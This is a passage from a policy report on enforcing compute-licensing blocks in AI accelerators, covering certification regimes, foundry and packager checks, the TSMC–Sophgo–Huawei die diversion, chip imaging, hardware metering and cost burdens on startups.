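A regulator could certify the company, each design or the finished chips.

| What the regulator certifies | What evaluators examine | What this can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Design procedures, staff, sites and key storage | That the company is able to build and protect a licensing block | One design in which the company leaves the block out or weakens it |
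| Design | Circuit descriptions, layout file and boot code | That the block is present and that no route around it is visible | A foundry that makes a different design, or firmware that somebody loads later |
| Finished chip | Samples from production | That the chip stops without a licence and appears to match the approved design | A hidden override, if evaluators have only tested the chip from outside |

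Company certification is the cheapest kind, and a government can introduce it quickly. The foundry rule took full effect within about two weeks of publication, with 33 designers already approved. Design certification is the most important kind for a mandate, because only the design shows whether work can bypass the licensing block, but it is also the slowest. Companies have submitted security products to outside evaluation for decades, and those evaluations give some idea of how long design certification would take.

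**FIPS 140-3** is the standard that the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. A company hires an accredited laboratory to test its module, and the laboratory sends its report to a programme that the US standards agency NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency. Government reviewers question the laboratory and, if satisfied, issue a certificate that normally lasts five years. In recent years the process has often taken more than a year, much of it spent waiting for a reviewer. Laboratory and consulting fees commonly run from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred thousand.

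A licensing block checks signatures and protects keys, so it would fit this programme fairly well. NIST already has rules for validating a module that is only one part of a larger chip. But a FIPS certificate would cover only the cryptography, so a certified block could verify every signature correctly while the accelerator around it ignored the result.

**Common Criteria**, an international system, suits a mandate better because it lets a government write its own security requirements for a type of product. A regulator could include a requirement that the accelerator do no arithmetic beyond its licensed allowance. At the higher levels of assurance, which makers of passport and bank card chips routinely seek, evaluators study the product's internal design, attack samples, and inspect the sites where the company develops and makes it. These evaluations commonly take several months to well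 over a year and can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more.

Evaluation would add little to a large designer's cost per chip. If evaluating a new TPU cost $5 million, several times the usual price, and Google made a million of them, the evaluation would add $5 to a chip that costs about $12,000. The added cost per chip would be far higher for a startup that makes only a few thousand.

Delay would cost a hyperscaler much more. Google announces a new TPU generation about once a year. If evaluators started only when the first chips came back from the foundry and took a year, each TPU would get its certificate at about the time Google announced the next one.

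Evaluators can do most of their work before the accelerator exists. Common Criteria already allows this for bank cards. The chip is evaluated once, and the company that writes the card's software can then rely on that certificate and have only its software and the integration with the chip evaluated. For AI chips, evaluators could spend a year or more on a standard licensing block and then carry out a much shorter review each time a company built it into an accelerator. The review would have to establish whether data can bypass the block, whether a test mode switches it off, and whose signatures the boot code accepts. It could run alongside the physical design work and finish before the layout went to the foundry.

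The certificate for each accelerator should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the layout file. Any change to the file would change the fingerprint, so a foundry could tell whether it had received the approved version without understanding the circuits. Designers often correct mistakes in a chip after the first samples arrive, and each correction would need a new fingerprint, so the evaluators would need a fast procedure for changes that don't affect the licensing block, perhaps with a limit of a few days.

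Firmware creates a similar problem because a FIPS certificate applies only to specific versions. A company that fixes a security flaw may have to choose between running the certified version and the patched one. This is another reason to put as much of a mandate's license check as possible into circuits, or into a small piece of firmware that seldom changes.

Even good evaluations miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that an attacker with physical access and the right equipment could extract secret keys from Infineon security chips. The flaw had been in Infineon's cryptographic library for 14 years, and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels had missed it. Infineon wanted its chips to be secure, whereas the designer of an in-house AI chip might hide a weakness on purpose, which would be much harder for evaluators to find.

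In both programmes the company normally chooses and pays the laboratory. This gives laboratories a reason to be lenient, and there are so few designers of large AI chips that losing one customer would hurt a laboratory's business. Under a mandate, the regulator should assign the laboratory and collect the fee. A second team should also re-examine some designs without knowing what the first team found.

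Under an international pause, governments would also have to decide whose laboratories to trust. More than 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but the worldwide agreement generally covers only certificates at the lower levels of assurance or those based on requirements that the members have written together. China isn't a member. Governments that didn't trust an American laboratory would want their own experts to see the designs, and Google and Nvidia would resist that. A shared, published licensing block would reduce how much each government needed to see, though someone would still have to check how it connected to the rest of the chip.

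A workable system would use all three kinds of certification but rely on some more than others. A company would have to be certified before it could submit a design, and would have to let inspectors visit, as BIS's approved designers already agree to do. No covered chip could go into production without a design certificate. Laboratories would then test random samples of finished chips to confirm that they stop working when the licence expires, and open a few to compare them with the approved layout.

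### Design-service firms as a point of control

A design-service firm produces the chip's physical layout, so it sees nearly everything an evaluator would want. If JPMorgan is right that Broadcom and Marvell have about 90% of the custom AI chip market, a regulator could reach most in-house designs by certifying those two American companies.

DIGITIMES forecasts that custom chips will make up 59% of shipments in 2027 and Nvidia's chips 35%. If Broadcom and Marvell account for 90% of the custom chips, they would have roughly 53% of all shipments, and adding Nvidia would bring the total to about 88%. If AMD supplied most of the remaining 6%, rules for these four companies would cover up to 94% of shipments.

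The true share could easily be lower, because the two forecasts may not count the same chips. If JPMorgan's figure measures revenue, it could also understate Amazon's part of the market, because Amazon reportedly pays its design partners much less than Google pays Broadcom. Even 94% would leave 6% uncovered, which would allow a 90% cut in compute but not a 99% cut.

A certified design-service firm could have three duties. It could keep an approved licensing block in its library of ready-made circuits, so that customers didn't have to develop their own. It could refuse to send a foundry any covered layout that lacks a design certificate. And it could keep the design files for inspectors and report each new project early, which would give a regulator at least a year's notice before the chip existed.

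However, such a firm shouldn't be the one to certify the design. Google is one of Broadcom's most important customers, and Broadcom would be reluctant to tell a regulator that Google's latest TPU had a way around the licence. Broadcom is still useful as a second source, because it doesn't run the data centres and so has less to gain from a hidden override than Google does, and it has more customers to lose if it is caught. But a regulator would find it hard to punish Broadcom by revoking its certificate, because that would hold up chips for all its customers, including those that had done nothing wrong. Fines, or a ban on new projects for one customer, would be more credible threats.

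The foundry rule adds no definition of "designer" to the export regulations, so it is unclear who counts as the designer when two companies share the work. This makes little difference for the TPU, because Alphabet and Broadcom are both approved. It matters more for OpenAI, which is designing its accelerator with Broadcom but was not on the first list of approved companies. A mandate should make the company that specifies the chip responsible for getting the certificate, and make the design-service firm separately liable if it knowingly delivers a layout that differs from the approved one.

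Some designers could avoid design houses. Nvidia, AMD and Apple do their own physical design and order directly from foundries, and Cerebras and Tesla also have experienced chip teams. Among the hyperscalers, Amazon is probably the closest to independence, since Annapurna Labs already does much of the work on Trainium. Google has the money and engineers to take over more of the TPU, and it has become less dependent on Broadcom by bringing in MediaTek as a second partner. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably find it harder to do without design houses, at least for their next generation of chips.

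A designer could also switch to a smaller design house. Alchip and Global Unichip are both in Taiwan, so the US would need help from Taiwan's government to impose obligations on them directly. The US could do little to regulate VeriSilicon, a large Chinese design-service firm, or Huawei, which designs its own chips.

A rule that applied only to design-service firms would cover most custom chips in its first years, but fewer as the largest buyers took the work in-house. Every company that orders a covered chip should therefore have to get a design certificate, whether or not it uses outside help. Certifying Broadcom and Marvell early would still make sense, because they could start putting a standard block into many customers' designs sooner than each customer could develop its own.

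## What foundries and packagers can check

A design certificate does little good if the foundry then makes a different chip. The foundry and the packager handle every chip before it reaches a data centre, so a mandate could require them to check whether it is a powerful AI chip, whether its layout contains the approved licensing block, and whether the finished chip stops working without a licence. US export rules already require the first check. They don't cover licensing blocks, and foundries and packagers would need outside help to check for one.

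### Counting transistors without reading the design

The transistor limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rest on an estimate that a foundry can make itself:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density is the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. The foundry knows this figure because it runs the process, and it has to know the die's size to print the die. If a package contains several dies, the factory adds up their transistor counts.

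Suppose a process can fit 140 million transistors into a square millimetre, which is close to the published figure for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. A die then reaches 30 billion transistors at about 214 square millimetres, roughly a quarter of the area of an Nvidia H100. A package without high-bandwidth memory gets a higher limit in later years:

| Limit for the whole package | When it applies | Die area at 140 million per square millimetre |
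|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Now, and in later years for packages with high-bandwidth memory | 214 mm² |
| 35 billion | Exports completed in 2027, without high-bandwidth memory | 250 mm² |
| 40 billion | Exports completed in 2029 or later, without high-bandwidth memory | 286 mm² |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028. Presumably it meant the 35 billion limit to continue.

The formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because real designs don't pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At 140 million per square millimetre, the formula would give 114 billion, over 40% too many. The H100 is far above the limit by either count. But a 250-square-millimetre chip with the H100's real density would have about 25 billion transistors, and the formula would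 give 35 billion. For such a chip, the factory can instead use standard chip-design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

Dummy transistors complicate the layout estimate. They do no computing, but designers put them in empty areas to help etching and polishing come out evenly across the die. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to leave them out of the count. That seems reasonable, provided the software confirms that they aren't connected to the working circuits.

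Counting transistors works less well on older processes. Groq's first chip, made on a 14-nanometre process, has about 37 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die would need an area of 811 square millimetres to reach 30 billion transistors, close to the limit of about 858 square millimetres that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Almost any single die from such a process would therefore have fewer than 30 billion transistors and pass the check, however fast it was.

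The transistor count also can't show whether a chip has a licensing block. Petrie's 10,000 scattered blocks would add 0.5% to the transistors in an H100, which is too little to detect when the area formula is wrong by more than 40%.

### Why packagers have to attest too

BIS worries that another company will later join small dies into one package. At the density above, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 28 billion transistors, but a package with four of them has 112 billion. BIS therefore accepts the foundry's own count only if the foundry also packages the chip, at a site outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Otherwise an approved packager has to attest to the whole package's transistor count and, for the higher limits, attest that the package has no high-bandwidth memory.

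BIS's first list of approved packagers had 24 companies. It included Amkor and ASE, the largest independent packagers, and companies that run their own chip factories, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the foundry needs the attestation before it ships the wafers, when the final package doesn't exist yet. The packager can only describe the package it plans to build, and it needs technical details from the foundry even for that. The association also noted that a company that only tests chips can't confirm the count, because only the company that assembles the package sees what goes into it.

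A mandate could require the packager to describe the planned package before production and afterwards to report how many packages it had finished, the serial number of each, and the number of dies and memory stacks inside. Those reports would provide the first entries in the register of covered chips.

The regulator could then compare the packager's figures with those of its suppliers. If a foundry shipped a million good dies and the packager reported 400,000 packages with two dies each, the packager would have to account for the other 200,000 dies. Some would have failed during assembly, and the packager could show the inspector the broken dies. Deliveries of high-bandwidth memory would provide a second check, since a different company makes the memory.

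### The dies that reached Huawei

In 2020, US sanctions stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Yet between the first US controls on AI chips and the foundry rule of January 2025, TSMC made a large number of AI dies that ended up with Huawei. According to a Reuters report that TechSpot summarised, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC.

TSMC thus received the order from Sophgo, a customer it was allowed to serve. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. It describes the product as a compute chiplet, the die that does the arithmetic in a package of several dies. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

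In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found one of the dies inside. It matched the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of AI chips at 7 nanometres or below, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies and issued the foundry rule.

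Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that more than two million had reached Huawei. A 910B is rated at about a third of an H100's speed, so three million of them would equal about one million H100s, or 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is half of the 10% that a 90% cut could leave running. Some of the dies will have been faulty, and Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory to use them, so the real contribution was probably smaller.

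Under the present transistor limit, TSMC would probably have needed a licence to send the dies to Sophgo in China. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the compute die in Huawei's original Ascend 910 measured 456 square millimetres. A die of that size counts as about 41 billion transistors, which is above today's limit of 30 billion but below the 50 billion that BIS used as a warning sign in 2023. TSMC could not have told from the count that the design was Huawei's.

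TechInsights could examine a 910B because Huawei sells the chip. Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own buildings, so an outside laboratory may never get hold of one. Under a mandate, inspectors would need a legal right to take samples of in-house chips, or a missing licensing block could go unnoticed for years.

In April 2025 Reuters' sources said that TSMC might have to pay a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in illegal transactions. The Commerce Department had taken no official action against TSMC at that point, and it doesn't appear to have announced a fine since.

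In June 2026 two senators, one from each party, asked the administration to stop contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). By August a House member was calling for the government to enforce chipmakers' existing duty to check their customers (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*), which suggests some doubt in Congress that the government was enforcing it.

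BIS's November 2026 rule had a much faster effect. Under it, a low transistor count no longer exempts Chinese designers' chips from the licence requirement. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies had relied on packagers' confirmations. By November 20, four days after the rule's release, TSMC was halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained US licences. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that most Chinese designers will have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

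Samsung also paused some shipments. The Financial Times, which 박 cites, named ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung customers in China. The pause didn't cover all their chips, and its extent is unclear. It also affected smartphone chips, which one industry source expected the US to approve, though the source thought the wait would disrupt production.

A mandate could use the same power to stop production, but the government would have to tell the foundry which orders to refuse. BIS now does this largely based on the designer's location, which wouldn't show whether, for example, Google's next TPU has a working licensing block.

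### Finding the licensing block in a layout file

A foundry may not be allowed to check a chip's design for the block. It has the complete layout of every chip it makes, but BIS notes that its contract with the customer may forbid it to analyse confidential material such as the design file. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which compete with each other. They send it their most valuable designs partly because it has promised not to study them.

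Even with permission to examine a design, TSMC's engineers would have to reconstruct the circuit from billions of shapes before they could tell whether it enforced a licence. The evaluators who certify the design are in a much better position to judge that.

The foundry can more easily confirm that it has received the approved design, by comparing the layout file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one in the design certificate. But the fingerprint covers only the file the designer sends. Before making photomasks, the foundry may add dummy shapes, and it adjusts the pattern to allow for distortion when light passes through the mask. The mask data will therefore differ from the approved file even when everyone is honest. The foundry would have to keep records of these steps so that inspectors could repeat them for a sample of designs and check that they got the same masks.

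A foundry could also insert the licensing block into the chip's layout. Chip designers often license ready-made circuits from suppliers that want to keep the details secret. Sometimes the designer works with an empty frame that shows only the circuit's outline and connection points, and the foundry replaces it with the real circuit before making the masks. A regulator could supply the licensing block in the same way. Google would place the frame in its TPU design but never handle the real circuit, so it couldn't weaken it.

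Google would still design everything around the frames, so it could connect a block to an unimportant part of the chip. The foundry would then insert the block correctly, but the block would be useless. With Petrie's scattered blocks, software at the foundry could count the frames and reject a layout that had 6,000 when the certificate required 10,000. The software could not easily tell whether data could bypass the blocks, so the evaluators would have to determine that before issuing the certificate.

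These checks would need a law that overrides the contracts, but the law could be narrow. It would allow the foundry to compute a fingerprint, insert the block, count the frames and report the results. Customers would probably accept this more readily than a general right for the foundry or the government to study their designs.

### Comparing the silicon with the layout

Someone has to open a chip and inspect it to find out what a foundry has made, as opposed to the design it received. The best public test of this is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four chips from different generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

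The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one team made 40 small changes to the layout files to represent changes a dishonest factory might make to the silicon. The other team searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were. It removed material from the chips with chemicals and polishing, photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope, and lined up thousands of images with the layouts. Its software then compared each standard cell, a small ready-made group of transistors that performs one logical operation, with the cell in the same place in the layout file.

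They found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one in the three older chips. The three they missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one for every 3,000.

That is an impressive result for a university laboratory, and the researchers thought that cleaner conditions and better microscopes would improve it. But an AI accelerator is much harder to check, because its die is very large and may fit about ten times as many transistors into each square millimetre as a 28-nanometre chip. If an accelerator had a billion standard cells and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the software would raise about 330,000 false alarms, which would take one person nearly three years to review at one minute each. The results on 28-nanometre chips suggest that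 the software would detect less and raise more false alarms at smaller sizes unless the images improved.

The comparison also covered only the lowest layers. A factory could keep every cell but disconnect a licensing block by changing the wiring above, and those images would look the same. Some changes are even harder to see. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how to sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, which leaves the shapes in the layout unchanged. Other researchers later found a way to make such changes visible under an electron microscope, but it requires an additional inspection.

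X-rays can reach smaller features and show the wiring in three dimensions. *Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits with Macro- to Nanoscale Zoom* (Holler et al., 2019) describes their use on a 16-nanometre chip, and *High-Performance 4-nm-Resolution X-ray Tomography Using Burst Ptychography* (Aidukas et al., 2024) reports resolving details of about 4 nanometres in a piece of a 7-nanometre processor. So no physical barrier prevents imaging the circuits in a modern chip, but covering a whole chip is hard. The 2019 scan covered a region about 0.3 millimetres across, and an H100 would need roughly 9,000 squares of that size. The method also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and there are only a few dozen in the world.

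Inspectors could save time by imaging only the licensing blocks and the circuits next to them. Petrie's 10,000 blocks would have 400 million transistors, which would occupy about 4 square millimetres at the H100's density. Inspectors would have far less area to image if they took a random sample of a few hundred blocks. The images would confirm that the foundry had built the blocks correctly, but inspectors could still miss a bypass elsewhere on the die.

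Imaging is designed to catch a dishonest foundry, which is probably not the main danger for a TPU. To make TPUs without the block, TSMC would need different masks, which cost millions of dollars for an advanced process, and many of its engineers would know about them. Google could more easily hide a weakness in the design that evaluators approve. Imaging would matter more under an international pause, in which a government might order its own foundry to make unlicensed chips and keep them secret.

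### Chips that stay locked until someone activates them

Neither layout checks nor imaging can show how many chips a foundry has made. Chip designers have worried about this for a long time, because a factory that has the masks can run extra wafers and sell the chips itself. One proposed remedy is hardware metering, in which every chip leaves the production line inactive and needs an individual code to start working. (It is unrelated to the meter in a licensing block, which measures how much computing a chip has done.)

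Alkabani and Koushanfar (2007), in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*, described a version that works as follows:

1. The designer adds many extra states to the circuit that controls the chip's sequence of operations. In these states the chip does nothing useful.
2. Tiny random differences between transistors give each finished chip its own identity, which determines the state it starts in.
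3. The foundry reads out the starting state and sends it to the designer.
4. The designer, who alone has the map of all the states, works out the inputs that lead from there to normal operation.
5. The foundry enters those inputs, and the chip starts to work.

Because each chip needs a different code, the designer knows how many chips the foundry has activated. The design also had "black hole" states that a chip couldn't leave, so that the designer could disable the chip remotely.

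The scheme protects an honest designer from a dishonest factory. Under a mandate, the designer of an in-house chip might be the dishonest one, so an outside verifier would have to issue the codes. Google also couldn't be allowed to keep the map of states, which would be difficult to arrange if its own engineers had drawn it. Related schemes, which lock a chip's logic with a secret key, have a similar weakness. Google would have both the locked design and a working chip, which were all that Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) needed to recover the key for most of their test circuits in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms*.

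A licensing block avoids this problem because it checks a digital signature, and knowing the design doesn't help anyone forge one. It can also serve as hardware metering without extra circuits. A new chip has no licence, so it can't run until the issuer sends its first one. The issuer could refuse to send that licence until the packager had entered the chip in the register. If TSMC made 50,000 TPUs that nobody reported, they would be unable to run, assuming their licensing blocks worked.

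Factories need to test chips to find the faulty ones before shipping them. Much of this testing feeds signals through the circuits piece by piece and doesn't require the chip to operate normally. For the rest, the issuer could give the factory licences that last only a few minutes. A test mode that ignored the licence would be more convenient, but it would have to be impossible to switch back on after the chip left the factory.

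During testing, factories also blow fuses that can permanently turn parts of a chip on or off, for example to disable faulty sections. If one fuse disabled the licensing block, a company could build exactly the layout that evaluators had approved, then blow that fuse in a fraction of a second. The design certificate should therefore list every fuse that affects the block, and inspectors should read the fuses of sample chips.

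### Testing samples after production

A foundry can give sample chips to an independent laboratory, which can let their licences expire and check whether the chips stop working. The foundry can't guarantee that the licensing block will remain effective for years, particularly if Google later loads new firmware.

Few samples are needed. If a share *f* of the chips does not enforce the licence, the chance of finding at least one such chip among *n* random samples is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding one takes 29 samples when 10% of the chips are bad and 299 when 1% are. A 90% cut in compute could tolerate the first share and a 99% cut the second, so a few hundred tests would be enough even for the stricter target. This assumes that a bad chip always fails the test, but one with a hidden override would pass.

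The inspector has to choose the samples, and from all the chips. If Google picked them, or if the packager had an unreported second production line, the calculation would mean nothing. Ideally, some samples would come from the packager and others from working machines in data centres. The data-centre samples should be tested with the firmware already on them, since a chip that behaved well at the factory could have received different firmware afterwards.

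The laboratory can return most of the chips unharmed, but imaging destroys the ones it is used on. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 for a TPU, destroying 29 would cost about $350,000. Imaging only a few might be enough, because all chips from one set of masks should have the same circuits. The laboratory would need new samples whenever the foundry changed a mask.

### Cost, trade secrets and the foundry's incentives

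Comparing fingerprints costs almost nothing, and inserting a standard block would add little to the work foundries already do. The foundry should check the file as soon as it arrives, because if it found a mismatch only after making the masks, the designer could lose millions of dollars and weeks of production over an honest mistake.

Imaging would need special equipment and skilled staff, and a regulator would have to pay for both. Pictures detailed enough to check a TPU would also reveal trade secrets about Google's design and how TSMC builds its transistors, which competing foundries would like to know. TSMC can't prevent this entirely, since companies such as TechInsights already open chips that are on sale, but it would have good reason to object to foreign inspectors taking its newest chips out of the country. To protect these secrets, the laboratory could work at a secure site near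 the factory and release only its conclusions. Governments that didn't trust the laboratory would want to send their own experts there.

TSMC has some reasons to be strict. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a designer it rejected would have few alternatives, and it depends on American equipment and software that the US government could withhold. But it also earns much of its revenue from the companies whose designs it would be checking. If it rejected doubtful layouts, it might lose orders to a less strict foundry, unless the same duty applied to Samsung and Intel.

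Past fines may be too small to outweigh that. In 2023 the hard-disk maker Seagate paid $300 million, about 27% of the value of the goods, over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion. TSMC's gross margin is above 50%, so a fine at that rate would take only about half of its gross profit on the illegal orders, and only if the violation were discovered. A fine at the legal maximum of twice the sales would be a real deterrent.

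Large fines are fair only if the duty is clear. A foundry can reasonably be held responsible for a missing certificate, a wrong fingerprint or an unreported wafer, because it can check for all of these itself. If it were also responsible for a flaw that Google had hidden from trained evaluators, it would have to study every customer's design to protect itself, and its customers would oppose the mandate to prevent that.

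## Startups and RISC-V designs

Nvidia and Google could spread the cost of certification over huge numbers of chips, but a company with one new product could not. New designers keep appearing, and free hardware designs make it easier to become one. These free designs also raise the worry that anyone could copy one, delete the licensing block and have a factory make the chip.

### Four new designers

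Tenstorrent sells AI processors and complete servers. In October 2026 it raised $1.5 billion at a $6.2 billion valuation (Rojas, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*, 2026). It also licenses its processor designs to other chipmakers, and its funding announcement describes no plans for its own factories (Move the Needle, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia’s AI computing*, 2026). By the company's figures, its Blackhole chip does up to 745 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives the chip a TPP of 5,960, so a mandate with a threshold of 4,800 would require it to have a licensing block.

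Etched and MatX have narrower products. Etched's Sohu chip runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Former Google engineers founded MatX, which is designing a chip for large language models. OpenAI is much bigger than any of these companies, but it is just as new to designing chips.

| Designer | Product | Manufacturer | On BIS's approved list in June 2025? |
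|---|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | AI chips, servers and licensed designs | TSMC for Blackhole | No |
| Etched | Chip for transformers | TSMC | No |
| MatX | Chip for large language models | TSMC (planned) | No |
| OpenAI, with Broadcom | Accelerator for its own use | TSMC, and possibly Samsung for the next generation | OpenAI no, Broadcom yes |

BIS may have approved some of these startups since. Those it hasn't approved can probably deal with foundries as authorised designers, a temporary status that BIS plans to restrict after December 31. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that no list of authorised designers exists, so each foundry has to decide whether a startup qualifies.

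### What certification would cost a company with one product

The approval process at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires little paperwork. In April 2026, BIS estimated that 20 more approved designers would add 385 hours of it, or about 19 hours each. Showing a track record is harder for a startup. When BIS drew up its first list, the reviewing agencies considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips and how much it traded in them. BIS said the agencies would apply the same factors to later applicants.

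A startup ordering its first chip has no such history, but it can still apply because BIS accepts companies with "credible plans" to design chips. A refusal creates no new licence requirement and doesn't prevent a second application. But under a mandate, a refusal would stop production, so reviewers should give a company's record much less weight and rely on the evaluation of its design.

That evaluation would cost more than the paperwork. At $5 million, it would add $2,500 per chip for a startup that made 2,000 chips.

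Waiting for a certificate could cost even more. A startup with 150 employees might spend $5 million a month on salaries, design software and rent, so a six-month wait would cost it $30 million. That is 2% of what Tenstorrent has just raised, but a company that had raised $60 million would spend half its funding before it had anything to sell.

### Exempting small volumes

The simplest relief would be to exempt any designer that makes only a few chips, but a buyer could get around the mandate by ordering from several exempt designers. If each designer could make 10,000 chips a year without a licensing block, and each chip was as fast as an H100, a buyer could get 100,000 unlicensed chips in a year from ten startups.

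That would be about 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It would fit easily within the limit of a pause that aimed for a 90% cut, but would use up half of the compute allowed under a 99% cut. The larger problem is that one company would own all of these chips. The buyer would have almost 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, while its competitors' machines stood idle.

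Limiting the number of chips also makes little sense when they differ so much in speed. Cerebras's wafer-scale chip has a TPP of at least 250,000, about 16 times that of an H100. Under this exemption, Cerebras alone could supply one buyer with the equivalent of nearly 160,000 H100s a year.

A better rule would limit the total TPP of exempt chips that any one operator may run, whoever designed them. The November 2026 export rule has a suitable figure of 12 million TPP for a group of linked data centres, which is about 760 H100s. A buyer could not then raise its limit by splitting orders among ten startups. More than 260 operators would each have to reach the limit before their exempt chips made up 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The regulator would have to count affiliated companies as one operator and record exempt chips in the same register as all other chips.

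Designers would need a shared limit too. Because Tenstorrent licenses its designs, ten companies could each order a slightly different chip built around the same Tenstorrent processor and each claim an exemption. An exempt design could also end up with a much larger company. Liang (2026), in *Tenstorrent's Jim Keller says startup will outpace Cerebras*, reports that Tenstorrent's chief executive was courting Intel, Qualcomm and hyperscalers for licensing deals, acquisitions and chip deployments. The exemption could end on the day of an acquisition, but the chips already made would stay unlocked permanently.

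For that reason, it is safer to exempt small designers from some of the cost of certification than from the licensing block.

### Cheaper ways to comply

A ready-made licensing block would help startups most, especially if the regulator paid to develop and evaluate it and foundries gave it to customers free. A startup would then pay only for the shorter review of its own chip. If that review cost $500,000, it would add $250 per chip to a run of 2,000. The regulator could cover the fee for a company's first product at little public expense.

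Each manufacturing process would need its own version of the block. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* suggests that OpenAI may use both Samsung and TSMC for the same generation. The two foundries have different design rules, so the chip would need two layouts and two certificates. Startups usually begin with a single foundry, so this problem would mainly affect companies that can afford the second version.

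Provisional status would deal with the delay. BIS already lets an eligible designer work as an authorised designer for 180 days after it applies for approval. This carries some risk for an export rule, since chips exported during those 180 days may never come back. A mandate could reduce that risk, because every provisional chip would contain a licensing block. The issuer could give these chips licences that last a few days and stop renewing them if the design failed its review.

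A design may fail because its block doesn't work, and that is when the safeguard is both most needed and weakest. A provisional designer should therefore have a production limit as well as a time limit. A limit of a few thousand chips would let a startup supply its first customers and find its mistakes.

A startup could also rely on a certified design-service firm, using the firm's secure sites and procedures in place of those it lacks, although an independent laboratory would still have to certify the design. OpenAI is well placed to do this, since Broadcom already has approved status and experienced staff. Smaller companies may be turned away or find the arrangement expensive. Broadcom has little reason to take on a customer that wants 2,000 chips when Google wants millions, and a startup that does its own physical design would be paying for help it didn't need.

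The best combination would be a free licensing block, a short review and provisional production up to a limit. Exemptions from the block could then cover only prototypes and very small installations. Going through a design-service firm would be useful for companies that planned to hire one anyway.

### What RISC-V is

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an open specification of the instructions a processor can carry out. For example, one instruction adds the numbers in two of the processor's small storage slots and puts the result in a third. The specification defines the pattern of 32 ones and zeros that stands for this instruction and what the processor must do in response, but not the circuit that does the addition.

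RISC-V is an instruction set architecture, a specification of the instructions a processor can run. Companies that design general-purpose processors usually license one from Intel or Arm, according to a CSET analysis of RISC-V, but anyone can use RISC-V for free. Two RISC-V processors can run the same program even if their circuits are entirely different.

People often use "RISC-V" to mean the specification, published designs that follow it, or finished chips. A mandate can cover some of these much more fully than others.

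| | What it is | Example | What a mandate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document that defines instructions | The basic RISC-V instruction set | Very little, because the document contains no circuits to lock |
| Open-source design | Published code that describes a processor's circuits | Rocket, from the University of California, Berkeley | Require a block in chips based on it, but not recall the copies |
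| Manufactured chip | A piece of silicon | Tenstorrent's Blackhole | Stop the foundry order, refuse a licence or forbid its operation |

A processor design can be proprietary even if it follows an open specification such as RISC-V. SiFive, a California company, sells RISC-V designs and keeps many of the details private, much as Arm does with its own.

A factory also can't make a chip directly from a published design, which usually describes the circuit's logic but not the position of each transistor and wire. An engineer needs the foundry's confidential design kit and expensive software to turn the design into a layout for an advanced process. Open design kits exist for some much older processes, such as SkyWater's at 130 nanometres, but not for the ones TSMC uses for AI accelerators.

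### RISC-V inside AI accelerators

CSET notes that specialised AI chips typically use instruction sets their designers developed in-house. Many also contain RISC-V processors, often as small control cores that load data, start operations and synchronise the rest of the chip, while separate units do most of the multiplication.

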